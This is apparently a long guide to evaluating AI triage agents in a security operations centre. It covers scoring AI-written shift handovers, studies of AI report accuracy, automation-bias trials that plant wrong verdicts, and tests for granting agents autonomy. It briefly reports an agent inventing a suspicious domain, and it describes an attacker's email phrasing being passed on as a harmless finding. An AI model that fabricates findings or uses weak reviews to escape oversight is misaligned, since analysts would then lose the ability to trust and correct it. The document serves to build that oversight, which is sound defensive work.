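| Incoming person assesses the current status | They compare the system's state with what they are told | The analyst opens the live list of isolated machines |
| Delaying the transfer when the situation is unstable | The outgoing person stays until it settles | A draft can look finished while an attack is still spreading |

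Read-back is probably the most valuable of these for an AI-written summary, because it tests what the reader understood. If the incoming analyst says that the server's owner will phone when it is safe to reconnect, the outgoing analyst can reply that the owner is waiting for a call from the SOC. The summary may have been accurate but ambiguous, and comparing it with the logs wouldn't have revealed that. Reading the summary aloud doesn't count, since a person can do that without understanding it.

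Read-back is easiest when the two shifts can talk. One participant in Kent and colleagues' study, who worked from home, said that whispering through a handover at 7:00 while others in the house slept "isn't great". A remote team can do the read-back in writing. The incoming analyst types the three or four most urgent tasks in their own words, and the outgoing analyst confirms them before signing off.

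A fixed order makes gaps easier to see. If "containment still in force" always comes second, readers will notice an empty field and ask about it, but they could easily overlook the same omission in a paragraph. The field should never be blank, because the night shift needs to know whether someone checked and found nothing ("None, checked at 19:55") or nobody checked ("Not checked"). Investigation records distinguish "not found" from "not searched" for the same reason.

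The summary needs to state who takes over each incident and when, because an entry such as "night shift to follow up" can leave everyone on the shift assuming that someone else will do it. The person named must also be able to do the work. One participant described handing over requests that turned out to be outside the next analysts' remit or to need permissions they lacked. A program can check whether the recipient has the permissions needed for each pending task before the shift changes.

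These strategies come from observing experienced teams, which doesn't establish how much each one helps. The evidence for fixed protocols in general is stronger. Kent and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of hospital handovers in which standard protocols improved outcomes for patients, staff and organisations. Longer protocols, especially those with 12 or more items, led staff to pass on more information. This conflicts somewhat with the participants' wish for a shorter form. An agent could help by filling in the long form, although people would still have to read it.

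### How accurate AI-written reports are

Research on AI-written security reports concerns incident reports, which resemble handovers but have different readers and less urgent uses. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, built a system that reports on attacks in progress. A separate automated defence system supplies the likely stage of the attack, the key events with their times, and the action it has chosen with a rationale. DeepFaith converts these into fixed text fields, and a language model writes a short summary, a timeline and an explanation of the action. A checker then splits the report into individual claims and calculates a support score:

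F = (claims that match the evidence) / (all claims in the report)

If F is below 0.8, the system writes the report again.

The researchers staged attacks on a test network and compared DeepFaith with three simpler methods. They also classified the errors in 200 reports.

| Method | Claims supported | Invented events |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template filled in by rules | 72% | 5.2% |
| Language model with an ordinary prompt | 68% | 21.4% |
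| Language model told to reason first | 75% | 15.8% |
| DeepFaith | 92% | 6.1% |

The template invented the fewest events, but its rate of missing critical evidence was 22.5%. A checker that looked only for false statements would have rated it highly, which is a good reason to count omissions separately. The template's rates of unsupported claims (28%) and invented events (5.2%) are hard to reconcile, because Phan and colleagues define an invented event as a claim that matches no evidence. They don't explain the difference.

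Organising the evidence before the model writes seems to help more than checking the text afterwards. DeepFaith's support score was still 86% without the final check, but it fell to 79% without the instructions and constraints that tie the text to the evidence. The final check is also lenient, since a report can pass with one in five claims unsupported. In the researchers' worked example, the system accepts a report that scored 0.83.

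A claim also counts as supported if it matches the defence system's output, whether or not that output is true. In the same example, the defence system gives a 78% probability that the attacker is moving between machines. If it were wrong, a report repeating its conclusion would still get full marks. A handover check should therefore compare the summary with the original logs, not with an agent's earlier verdict. The study used Llama 2 13B, an old and fairly small model, so a current one may well do better. No analysts read the reports, so the results don't show whether the higher scores would have led to better decisions.

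Phan and colleagues report that *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) found that incident summaries written without human involvement often left out key details and introduced factual errors. Summaries produced with a person involved were more reliable. Like the DeepFaith results, these findings separate omissions from false statements. They also favour having the agent draft the summary and a person finish it.

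None of these studies tested an AI-written handover between SOC shifts, or measured whether one reduced the next shift's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from hospitals. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 1,600 patient records to evaluate handoff notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. The AI-written notes scored 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, while physicians' notes scored 4.36 and 4.50. The researchers found no critical risks to patients.

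That is encouraging for a drafting tool, but the physicians' notes were better on both measures. A SOC handover also differs from a hospital note because it may cover a dozen incidents instead of one patient, and because attackers may be trying to deceive the analyst. A rare bad note has little effect on an average rating, too. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) took a more useful approach for this purpose in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They examined AI-written summaries of 100 emergency visits section by section, and counted inaccurate statements separately from invented ones.

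### A procedure for checking a summary

A SOC can check its own summaries in much the same way:

1. Before opening the summary, the reviewer lists everything that has to carry over at the time of the handover. A program can extract most of it, such as open incidents, machines isolated and not yet released, disabled accounts and tasks with a deadline. The outgoing analysts add anything that exists only in their heads.
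2. The reviewer marks as critical each item whose omission could cause harm before the following handover.
3. The reviewer looks for each item in the summary and counts the missing ones as omissions.
4. The reviewer splits the summary into single statements and compares each with the tickets and action logs. A statement without a matching entry is unsupported, as it would be in the agent's investigation record.
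5. For each supported statement, the reviewer looks for a later entry that changes it. If there is one, the statement is stale.

The order matters because a reviewer who reads a well-written summary first will tend to list the items it contains. The results then go into two ratios and a count:

coverage = required items present / all required items

support = supported statements / all statements

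stale facts = supported statements that a later entry has overtaken

Suppose 20 items must be handed over one evening, and the summary covers 18 of them in one statement each. It also includes a nineteenth statement, that the finance employee has confirmed the morning's login wasn't theirs, but the ticket records only an unanswered call.

| Check | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 18 of 20, or 90% | Missing: a request for a replacement phone, and a payment server isolated at 16:20 that awaits release |
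| Support | 18 of 19, or 95% | Unsupported: the employee's confirmation |
| Stale facts | 1 | The summary lists an outside address as blocked, but an analyst lifted the block at 18:50 |

The summary could still do serious damage despite scores of 90% and 95%. Because it omits the phone request, somebody will have to make a second call to the help desk. Because it omits the server, the night shift doesn't know it has a server to release, so customers can't pay until someone outside the SOC complains. The unsupported statement could also do harm, because the night shift may decide that nobody needs to ring the employee.

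Averaging the two scores would hide this further, and so would raising the pass mark for coverage. With 20 items, a 95% pass mark allows one omission, which could be the server. The team needs a separate rule that no critical item may be missing, whatever the two scores are. The team should also treat false and stale statements about containment as critical, since an attacker may still be connected to a machine wrongly listed as isolated.

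Counting the three kinds of error separately also helps the team fix the agent. Omissions suggest that the agent doesn't search everywhere work is recorded. Unsupported statements suggest that its instructions don't rule out guessing. Stale facts usually mean that it drafted the summary too early or read the ticket but not the later log.

Sampling cannot easily show that handovers have no critical omissions. If the team checks 100 handovers and finds none, the 3/n rule shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. With two handovers a day, those checks take 50 days, and a 3% rate would still mean a critical omission about every 17 days. The team would be safer not relying on the model for these items. An ordinary program can query the EDR and the account system at 19:55 and list, at the top of the handover, every containment action that has no matching release. A language model could add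 an explanation to each line but should not be able to delete any.

The program also misses some things, such as a server that an engineer disconnected by pulling out the cable, or an informal promise to call a customer back at 22:00. People still have to add those. A team can test the whole arrangement by isolating a spare machine shortly before the end of a shift, then checking whether it appears in the handover and whether the night shift asks about it.

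The analysts' own summaries are worth checking in the same way. Participants in Kent and colleagues' study admitted that people forget things at the end of a long shift, so an AI summary with 90% coverage might be worse than the team's current handovers or considerably better. The team can only tell by scoring a few weeks of human summaries against the same kind of list.

### Using a model to grade the summary

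The full check might take a reviewer half an hour, so a team may want another model to do some of it. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, tested language models as graders of SOC reports. The researchers, at Panasonic, reviewed 13 guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners to develop 11 criteria for a good report. They include three that also suit a handover: prioritised next actions, a clear link between evidence and conclusion, and a clear boundary where responsibility passes to somebody else.

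The researchers turned the criteria into a checklist and built a grader called MESSALA. It scores each item twice, once from a simple prompt and once by breaking the item into detailed questions about the report, then combines the results. The researchers compared its scores with those of experienced practitioners on 40 real reports and 10 written by AI. The practitioners couldn't see each other's scores until they had finished.

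With GPT-4.1, MESSALA's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the practitioners', where 1 is perfect. The simple prompt alone reached 0.63, so the extra steps hardly improved the ranking. They did reduce the typical error from 1.27 to 0.88 points on a five-point scale, mainly because the simple prompt's scores were too high. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, had a correlation of only 0.38.

In another test, the researchers planted defects in 44 good reports, for instance by deleting the reasoning that led to a conclusion. MESSALA clearly identified the defect in 29 reports, partly identified it in 9 and missed it in 6. The simple prompt clearly identified the defect in 16. Okada and colleagues give MESSALA's detection rate as 86.4%, which includes the partial cases; the rate for clear identifications alone is 66%.

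MESSALA is good enough to help a junior analyst improve a draft. With GPT-4.1 mini, it takes about three minutes and costs about four cents per report, so a team could easily use it for every handover. It can detect a conclusion that lacks a reason, but it reads only the report. A handover that omits the isolated payment server can still be clear, well argued and seemingly complete, and a grader without access to the action log can't detect the omission. A model used to check coverage needs the independent list of required items.

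Quality judgements are also less consistent than counts. When a practitioner and one of the researchers applied the checklist to ten reports, they agreed on whether an item was satisfied only a little over 60% of the time. Two people are more likely to agree when they can look up the answer, as with "Does the summary list every isolated machine?", than when they have to judge quality, as with "Is the impact described adequately?"

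### Whether summaries are a good first use

Writing summaries may be a reasonable first task for an agent, because a summary changes no system, the outgoing analysts were present for most of what it describes and can correct it, and the work is tedious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists drafting incident updates for executives as a use of AI, provided that responders validate their accuracy before distribution. The same condition makes sense for handover summaries, because readers may act on them within minutes.

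Validation is the weak point because the person checking the draft is at the end of a twelve-hour shift. One of Kent and colleagues' participants described overworked analysts who just want to get the handover done, and the guidance lists overreliance and oversight fatigue among the risks of AI. Writing the summary made the outgoing analyst think back over the shift, which approving a fluent draft may not do. A quick safeguard is for the analyst to jot down, before opening the draft, the two or three things the night shift most needs to know. If the draft omits any of them, it needs a proper check.

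A summary can also pass on an attacker's words without showing where they came from. Suppose an intruder sends an email with the subject "approved penetration test", and the subject line is copied into a ticket. An analyst reading the ticket can see that the phrase came from a suspicious email. If the agent condenses this to "activity relates to an approved penetration test", the night shift will take it as a colleague's finding. Any statement that an incident is harmless should therefore name its source.

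Less obviously, the summaries can undermine the parallel run, which depends on analysts reaching their verdicts without knowing the agent's. Suppose the agent's evening summary attributes the finance employee's login to business travel. At 2:00, a new alert arrives for the same account, and both the agent and the night analyst, who has read the summary, dismiss it. The team counts their agreement as evidence that the agent is reliable, even though the summary may have influenced the analyst.

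Removing the agent's verdicts from the summary reduces this effect but doesn't end it, because the agent still chooses which incidents to include and how much space to give each one. The team could instead exclude every alert that involves an account or machine mentioned in a summary, but those alerts are the most likely to belong to real attacks, which are scarce. If the agent caught all 30 attacks and the team has to exclude 20, the upper bound on its miss rate rises from about 10% to about 26%.

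It is better to test the summaries in shadow mode as well. At the end of each shift, the agent writes a summary that nobody on duty sees, while the analysts write and use their own. The reviewer later checks both against the same list of required items. The team can then compare the agent's summaries directly with human handovers that the agent hasn't influenced.

The summary writer has to run separately from the agent that triages alerts, with its own account and no shared memory. It needs the analysts' notes and actions to describe the shift, which the triage agent must not see during a parallel run.

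## Advisory use: analysts reviewing the agent's recommendations

In advisory use, analysts see the agent's recommendation and decide whether to act on it. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent investigates an alert, attaches its evidence and proposes an action for an analyst to review and approve. The team is now testing the agent and the analyst together, since analysts may approve the agent's mistakes or reject its good advice.

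Suppose the agent misses a share m of attacks. Let u be the share of those missed attacks that the analyst also dismisses, and v the share of correctly flagged attacks that the analyst dismisses anyway. The pair's miss rate is

m × u + (1 − m) × v

Parallel running gives an estimate of m, but u and v depend on how analysts respond to the recommendation.

### A trial with planted wrong verdicts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured these responses for a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious. In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails. A control group worked without AI, while another group saw the agent's verdict and could read its reasons. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. For example, a malicious email would carry a "not malicious" verdict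 and a plausible reason for it.

| Email and agent's verdict | Wrong judgements, analysts shown the verdict | Wrong judgements, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, called malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the two middle rows show statistically significant differences. Analysts relied heavily on harmless verdicts but didn't simply approve malicious ones.

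With the planted errors, the agent missed 20% of attacks. The formula gives a miss rate of about 19% for an analyst and the agent together (0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.12), compared with about 18% for the control group. Together they caught roughly as many attacks as either would have caught alone, but raised fewer false alarms.

The analysts were reasonable to rely on the agent's "harmless" verdicts, since Bono had told them that 95% were correct. But analysts who do this can still let through nearly half of the attacks the agent misses.

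Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review harmless verdicts, because they mostly agree with them and the reviews take time. Microsoft's product already closes such emails itself. This saves a lot of work, but analysts lose the chance to catch the agent's misses. Analysts who saw the wrong verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks the agent had wrongly called harmless, while the control group caught 83%. With automatic closure, the miss rate of analyst and agent together would rise from 19% to about 30%. The agent would also move from advisory to operational use for dismissals. The results seem to better support giving analysts a sample of these emails with the verdict hidden.

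### Automation bias in other fields

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the predicted rate of following wrong advice on an easy identification task was 8.3% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 18.2% for the general public.

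Experts also sometimes follow wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The 7% is not comparable with the 61% above, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right.

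*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Bono's trial is a counterexample. Its participants were professionals with a financial reward for accuracy, although they were new to the agent.

Telling analysts to be more sceptical may only lead them to reject correct recommendations instead of accepting wrong ones. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. When *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) deliberately gave people misleading advice, accuracy on the affected cases fell from 51% to 44% among dermatology professionals and from 51% to 34% among non-experts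 judging art. In the art task, people who did better despite misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. A team therefore has to measure how analysts respond to both correct and incorrect recommendations.

### What the analyst should see, and in what order

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024, in an early trial at eSentire, a company that monitors customers' networks for attacks. About 31% of the queries concerned computer commands, typically what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious. CSIRO, the Australian science agency involved in the research, interprets this in its *AI cybersecurity study* as a preference for evidence over recommendations.

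That may be true, but GPT-4 couldn't search eSentire's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. This made it poorly suited to giving a verdict, which may be why few analysts asked for one. Singh and colleagues also had no data on whether GPT-4's answers improved decisions. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old and an agent gives a verdict whether or not anyone asks. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data.

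*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking experiment, more directly supports showing evidence first. It compared several ways of presenting an AI assistant's work on claims where the model's confidence was low. Showing only the evidence and search results was the only format that improved accuracy when the assistant's judgement was right without reducing it when the judgement was wrong.

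When analysts see the agent's recommendation, its presentation affects how accurately they judge alerts. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written reason, and 78% with a statement of what would change the recommendation. With a confidence bar and optional reasons, they were right 82% of the time, which is not significantly different from 78%. Novices tended to trust fluent prose too much. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether any of the displays improved on unaided work.

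Explanations help only if analysts use them. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a deployed tool whose explanations were little used and didn't make analysts more accurate. Asking analysts a specific question, such as what a recommendation assumes, may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who had to examine an AI-written plan's assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether it contained errors.

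A reasonable approval procedure based on these findings would be:

1. The analyst opens the alert and the agent's evidence, with the verdict, confidence score and proposed action hidden.
2. The analyst enters a provisional verdict and action.
3. The system reveals the recommendation, its main assumption and anything the agent didn't search.
4. If the two verdicts differ, the analyst looks for a log entry that could settle the question.
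5. The analyst accepts, amends or rejects the recommendation and selects a reason.
6. The system carries out only the approved action on the approved target. Any later change needs a new approval.

For the finance employee's login, the main assumption might be that nobody in the company added the new phone. The analyst can check that by calling the employee.

Recording a provisional verdict before seeing the agent's takes analysts extra time, which matters during an attack. A team could require this step only for risky actions and a random sample of the others. Hiding the agent's verdict doesn't make the review fully independent, because the agent still chose which evidence to show.

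### Recording the decision

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single "accepted" box isn't enough: analysts can keep part of an agent's output and reject the rest. Two doctoral researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC and built an agent that could search the SOC's systems but not change them. Six experienced analysts then used it on 108 tickets. They kept at least some of the agent's text in 91% of the tickets, but its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. In 34 tickets they removed the proposed action, often while keeping nearly all of the investigation.

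A team should therefore record at least the following:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The analyst's provisional verdict, the agent's verdict and the final one |
| Action | Accepted, amended or rejected, with the original and final targets |
| Reason for a change | Agent's error, missing local knowledge, action already taken, or a difference in judgement |
| Evidence | Which entries the analyst opened before deciding |
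| Time | When the alert opened, when the recommendation appeared, when the analyst decided, and any interruptions |

An analyst's reason for rejecting a recommendation matters because a rejection doesn't always mean that the agent was wrong. In two of Banstola and colleagues' cases, somebody had already taken the proposed action. In another 15, the agent was unsure about a type of network traffic that analysts knew was normal for students. The team could fix that by giving the agent that information.

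Ticket times are also easy to misread. Banstola and colleagues included interruptions and shift changes in their measurements, so recorded times ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days. The three main users had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. The researchers estimate that the agent saved these analysts 30–50% of their time, but that figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took without it.

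The analysts rarely used the agent until it attached screenshots of the pages it had consulted. They had been unwilling to rely on its text alone, even when the text was correct. The agent's share of the SOC's tickets rose from near zero in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. A screenshot lets an analyst confirm a result without repeating the search, but it can't show whether the agent should have searched somewhere else.

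### What a high approval rate means

Banstola and colleagues' figures imply that analysts accepted the agent's verdict on all 38 alerts it called harmless. The agent may have been right every time, or analysts may have stopped looking for attacks once it called an alert harmless. Nobody independently established the right answers, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers find the analysts' corrections somewhat reassuring. In one case, an analyst asked where a suspicious web domain had come from and discovered that the agent had invented it. But one such case isn't enough to estimate how many fabrications analysts missed. Analysts also didn't add or strengthen an action in any of the 108 tickets, so their corrections provide little evidence about whether they would catch an attack the agent had missed.

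The approval rate depends on how often the agent's recommendations are right, how often the analyst approves right ones, and how often the analyst approves wrong ones. Very different combinations of these can produce the same rate.

| | Good agent, attentive analyst | Poor agent, inattentive analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 98% | 80% |
| Right recommendations approved | 99% | 97% |
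| Wrong recommendations approved | 10% | 97% |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong recommendations approved, per 100 reviewed | 0.2 | 19.4 |

**Known wrong recommendations** test whether analysts notice mistakes. The team takes cases with established answers and attaches recommendations that repeat the kinds of mistakes the agent has made before. A planted recommendation might propose closing a simulated attack because a search found nothing, or isolating laptop FIN-220 when the evidence concerns FIN-022. The software must block the planted action even if the analyst approves it. The team should never leave a real attack in the queue falsely marked as harmless to test an analyst.

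A few planted wrong recommendations aren't enough to rank individual analysts fairly. If an analyst approves 5 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true approval rate runs from about 9% to 49%. Pooling results across analysts gives a better estimate for the team. The team should also check whether the planted cases lead analysts to reject good recommendations.

**Blind re-review** of a random sample by a second analyst measures how often the approved recommendations were right. If the agent is almost always right but analysts approve most of the planted mistakes, they may perform well together until the agent gets worse. Probably nobody would notice when it did, so the risk is higher than the daily results suggest.

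**Review times** are the easiest check to run but the weakest. An analyst who approves an action after six seconds probably hasn't read seven queries carefully, but a ten-minute review may include time away from the screen. Times are most useful for comparing similar alerts. If the median falls from four minutes to forty seconds over two months, analysts may have become more skilled or stopped checking, and the team can plant more cases to find out which. Rajhans recommends also logging which explanations an analyst viewed before approving an action, though opening a panel doesn't prove that anyone read it.

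### What practitioners fear and accept

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) also identified over-reliance as the main concern. The researchers interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The sample included analysts, security engineers, managers, and red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. In interviews averaging 79 minutes, participants listed possible uses of language models, placed them on a grid of impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow, and then argued against it. Finally, they rated five risks that the researchers had chosen.

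Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." A few participants admitted they didn't always check a model's output. Their reasons included time pressure, fatigue, growing familiarity and persuasive but wrong explanations. A SOC manager described how people skip one review because it is easier, then skip more, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing.

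Participants were much more comfortable with models that write reports or summarise threat intelligence, and some already used them for this. Most wanted assistance rather than automation for core security decisions. A majority also wanted models to err towards false alarms. That would reduce missed attacks at first, but having more to review could make analysts less careful.

These are practitioners' views and don't measure how often over-reliance occurs. The participants were volunteers with experience of language models, mostly from Western Europe, and the researchers' list of five risks may have made those risks seem more important. Still, many participants wanted to adopt the technology despite their concerns because they felt competitive pressure, which could easily lead a team to skip the checks.

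### Whether a person should approve every action

The startup Strike48 surveyed 534 security and IT leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of these, 47% said people carry out or approve agents' actions, 23% let agents act within defined boundaries, and 30% gave them high or full autonomy.

People who want a human to approve every action want an identifiable person to answer for each one. A security chief in Thurner and colleagues' study pointed out that a customer hit by ransomware would want accountability, whatever technology was involved. An executive at the software company Splunk argues in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement* that responsibility stays with named leaders even when an AI system acts. If so, accountability doesn't depend on approving each action. Approval still gives someone a chance to stop a mistake, but this is only useful if that person would notice it.

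Routine approval may weaken accountability. Participants in Thurner and colleagues' study thought that analysts feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with an AI system. An analyst who approves 200 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift, with no breaks or other work, has an average of 3.6 minutes for each. Blaming the analyst for a bad approval would be unfair when the team designed a job that nobody could do carefully.

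Opponents also object to the delay. One analyst in the study thought acting too late was riskier than a mistaken lockout, since an administrator can unlock the account the next day. Another considered automated actions too risky. Sasha Slankamenac of Dariel tells IT-Online that people should instead use their judgement to set policies and thresholds and to approve the most important decisions.

Planted cases can partly settle the dispute for each action class. Suppose 97 of 100 recommended laptop isolations are right and analysts reject only one of the three wrong ones. Requiring approval spares one employee an interruption but delays the response to 97 attacks, which is not worth it for laptops. Preventing one wrongful isolation of a payment server might justify the delay, but a team that catches only one mistake in three should first improve its reviews.

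Completed investigations still need checking even when an analyst must approve the agent's recommendations. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos says the first 90–180 days are especially important for these reviews. They can help a team find mistakes that both the agent and the analyst missed.

### Keeping junior analysts' skills

Reviewing an agent's recommendations requires the skills that junior analysts normally develop by investigating routine alerts, which are the first work the agent takes over. In Strike48's survey, 42% of leaders said they were retraining Tier 1 analysts to supervise agents. Infosecurity Magazine also cites a survey by the security company Swimlane, in which 24% of SOC analysts felt AI had limited their ability to build skills.

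An analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study compared the possible loss of skill to forgetting how to read a paper map, and warned of a generation that couldn't work without AI. Some participants thought AI helps juniors most, but others thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors. Banstola and colleagues gave their agent only to more experienced analysts for the same reason. Even so, one of those analysts later said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

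The same analyst said the agent left more time to examine tickets in depth, so it may also help people learn. None of these studies measured analysts' unaided skill before and after months of AI use, so the size of any loss is unknown. Bono's results suggest that recent practice matters as well as seniority. Analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails, probably because they spend more time on reported phishing.

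A sensible precaution is to have every analyst investigate some alerts without the agent each week, including a few from simulated attacks, and discuss the results with a senior colleague. Junior analysts should do this before they start approving recommendations. The unaided cases also give the team a current baseline for judging how analysts perform with the agent, and practice for when the agent is unavailable.

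## The evidence for operational use, and the grounds for withdrawing it

After some months of advisory use, somebody has to decide whether the agent may carry out an action without asking first. By then the evidence sits in replay results, the parallel run, calibration tables and analysts' reviews. A decision file brings it together for one action class, in a few pages that the people signing can read in full. It contains:

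- **Results** for this class alone, as counts, with real and simulated attacks listed separately
- **The miss rate** and its upper bound
- **Calibration** around the score at which the agent will act
- **Review quality**, meaning how many planted wrong recommendations the analysts rejected
- **Rollback**, with the date of the last rehearsal and how long it took
- **Enforced permissions**, with proof that the agent's account can't act outside the class
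- **Known gaps**, such as machines or attack types that nobody tested
- **The exact version** of the model, instructions, tools and log sources
- **A named owner** who answers for the agent's actions

The list of gaps is the easiest part to neglect. Aaron Bugal of Sophos recommends in PCQuest that teams test whether their systems still record important events under unusual load, because an AI system can't investigate evidence that nobody collected. If the login server stops writing logs when busy, the owner should know that before signing.

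### One request passes and the other fails

Suppose a company with several thousand laptops has six months of live results, and the SOC manager asks for authority to let the agent isolate laptops and disable administrators' accounts. When the team sorted the actions by risk, it reserved the decision to disable administrators' accounts for a person, so the file also has to show whether the results justify changing that. All figures are invented.

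| | Isolating laptops | Disabling administrators' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions proposed on live alerts | 150, of which 1 was wrongful | 12, none wrongful |
| Upper bound on the wrongful share | 3% | 22% |
| Attacks that needed the action but got no proposal | 6 of 155 (upper bound 7.5%) | 2 of 14 (upper bound 39%) |
| Calibration | Average score 0.97; 99% were right | Too few cases to check |
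| Planted mistakes that reviewers rejected | 9 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Rollback rehearsal | Reconnected within 5 minutes, including at night | Account restored in 10 minutes, but the overnight backup failed |
| Permissions | Limited to the laptop group; a test request for a server failed | The agent's role can disable any account |
| Known gap | Contractors' laptops | Forged evidence against several administrators at once |
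| Decision | Limited operational use | Stays advisory |

The agent's record on administrators' accounts contains no wrongful action, but 12 cases are too few to rule out that one in five would be wrongful. At two cases a month, the team would need more than six years to collect the 150 cases with no wrongful action that would bring the upper bound on the wrongful-action rate down to 2%. Simulated takeovers would add cases faster, but the failed rehearsal and the overly broad permission would still rule the request out. The manager could instead request the milder action of ending an administrator's sessions, which needs its own file.

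The observed share of wrongful laptop isolations was 0.7%, which meets the pass mark of 2%, although the true share could be 3%. The heads of security and IT can reasonably accept that, since 3% would mean one more employee offline for a few minutes per hundred isolations than the pass mark allows. The six attacks the agent missed matter less than they would if it had authority to close alerts, because an analyst still looked at all six. Human approval also adds little for laptops, since analysts caught fewer than a third of the planted mistakes.

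Some practitioners would refuse both requests. In *Human in the Loop SOC Design* (2026), UnderDefense, which sells a SOC service combining AI with human analysts, sorts actions by whether someone can undo them. It puts isolating a machine in the same tier as suspending an account and requires approval for both. Requiring approval is right for a payment server but odd for a laptop that the help desk can reconnect in five minutes. In its own implementation guide from March, the company plans to automate isolation in the final phase. Grouping actions by target as well as by command removes most of this disagreement.

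### The promotion tests that practitioners propose

That March guide, UnderDefense's *The Complete AI SOC Implementation Guide* (2026), gives one of the few numerical tests for moving an agent up a stage. The agent must agree with analysts more than 90% of the time over 30 to 60 days of shadow running. The test's merits are that the team sets it beforehand and that a run of that length includes at least one month-end and a round of software updates.

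However, an agent that closes every alert could pass this test if analysts close more than 90% themselves. UnderDefense (2026) reports 99.3% agreement with a customer's team over 12,000 investigations in two weeks, but this figure has the same weakness. It leaves 84 disagreements, so if one in 200 investigations involved an attack, an agent could miss all 60 attacks and still reach 99.3%.

A test of a fixed number of days also provides more evidence in a SOC that receives more alerts. With 50 alerts a day and one attack per 200 alerts, a 60-day run includes about 15 attacks, and catching all of them is compatible with a miss rate as high as 18%. With 500 alerts a day, the run includes about 150 attacks, and catching all of them is compatible with a miss rate as high as 2%.

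UnderDefense's *AI SOC Deployment Playbook* specifies 5 to 15 tests of each detection before the agent gains more autonomy over it. These tests are a good way to find a broken search, but passing them is weak evidence of reliability, because five tests without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of 45%.

The July guide on human approval allows an agent to be promoted only on its measured false-positive performance and with a human administrator's agreement. Keeping the decision with a person is sensible, but false-positive performance does not account for missed attacks.

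Bugal's review of completed investigations, which lasts 90 to 180 days, starts after automation begins. It can catch errors that a shadow run missed, but by then the agent's mistakes have had real effects, so it can't replace the earlier UnderDefense test. More than half of the cases in Sophos's managed service close without an analyst, according to PCQuest, which doesn't give a miss rate.

Microsoft describes a first stage of AI adoption in which analysts use a chatbot but still make the decisions. Its signals for moving to the next stage include regular use, growing adoption and an acceptable-use policy. These conditions are reasonable for a chatbot but would be poor grounds for giving an agent authority, since heavy use can also mean that analysts have stopped checking the output.

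A better test for a SOC would set a minimum number of days, a minimum number of attacks and a maximum number of misses for each action class. Analysts would have to reach their verdicts without seeing the agent's. Many small SOCs won't see enough live attacks to pass this test for dismissals.

### How many SOCs already let agents act

Strike48's November 2026 survey suggests that many organisations have already made this decision. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 74% of the 534 security and IT leaders surveyed had deployed agents in their SOC, and 30% of teams allowed them high or full autonomy. The respondents worked in the UK, Canada and the US, at organisations with at least 200 employees. Strike48 ran the survey itself and sells a platform of AI agents for SOCs, so it benefits if readers conclude that their peers have already adopted agents.

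The reported rise from 36% in May is hard to interpret because part of it may come from a different sample or a different question. Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) shows that the May survey covered only 100 leaders, and it describes the 36% as organisations with agents in production "for a single use case".

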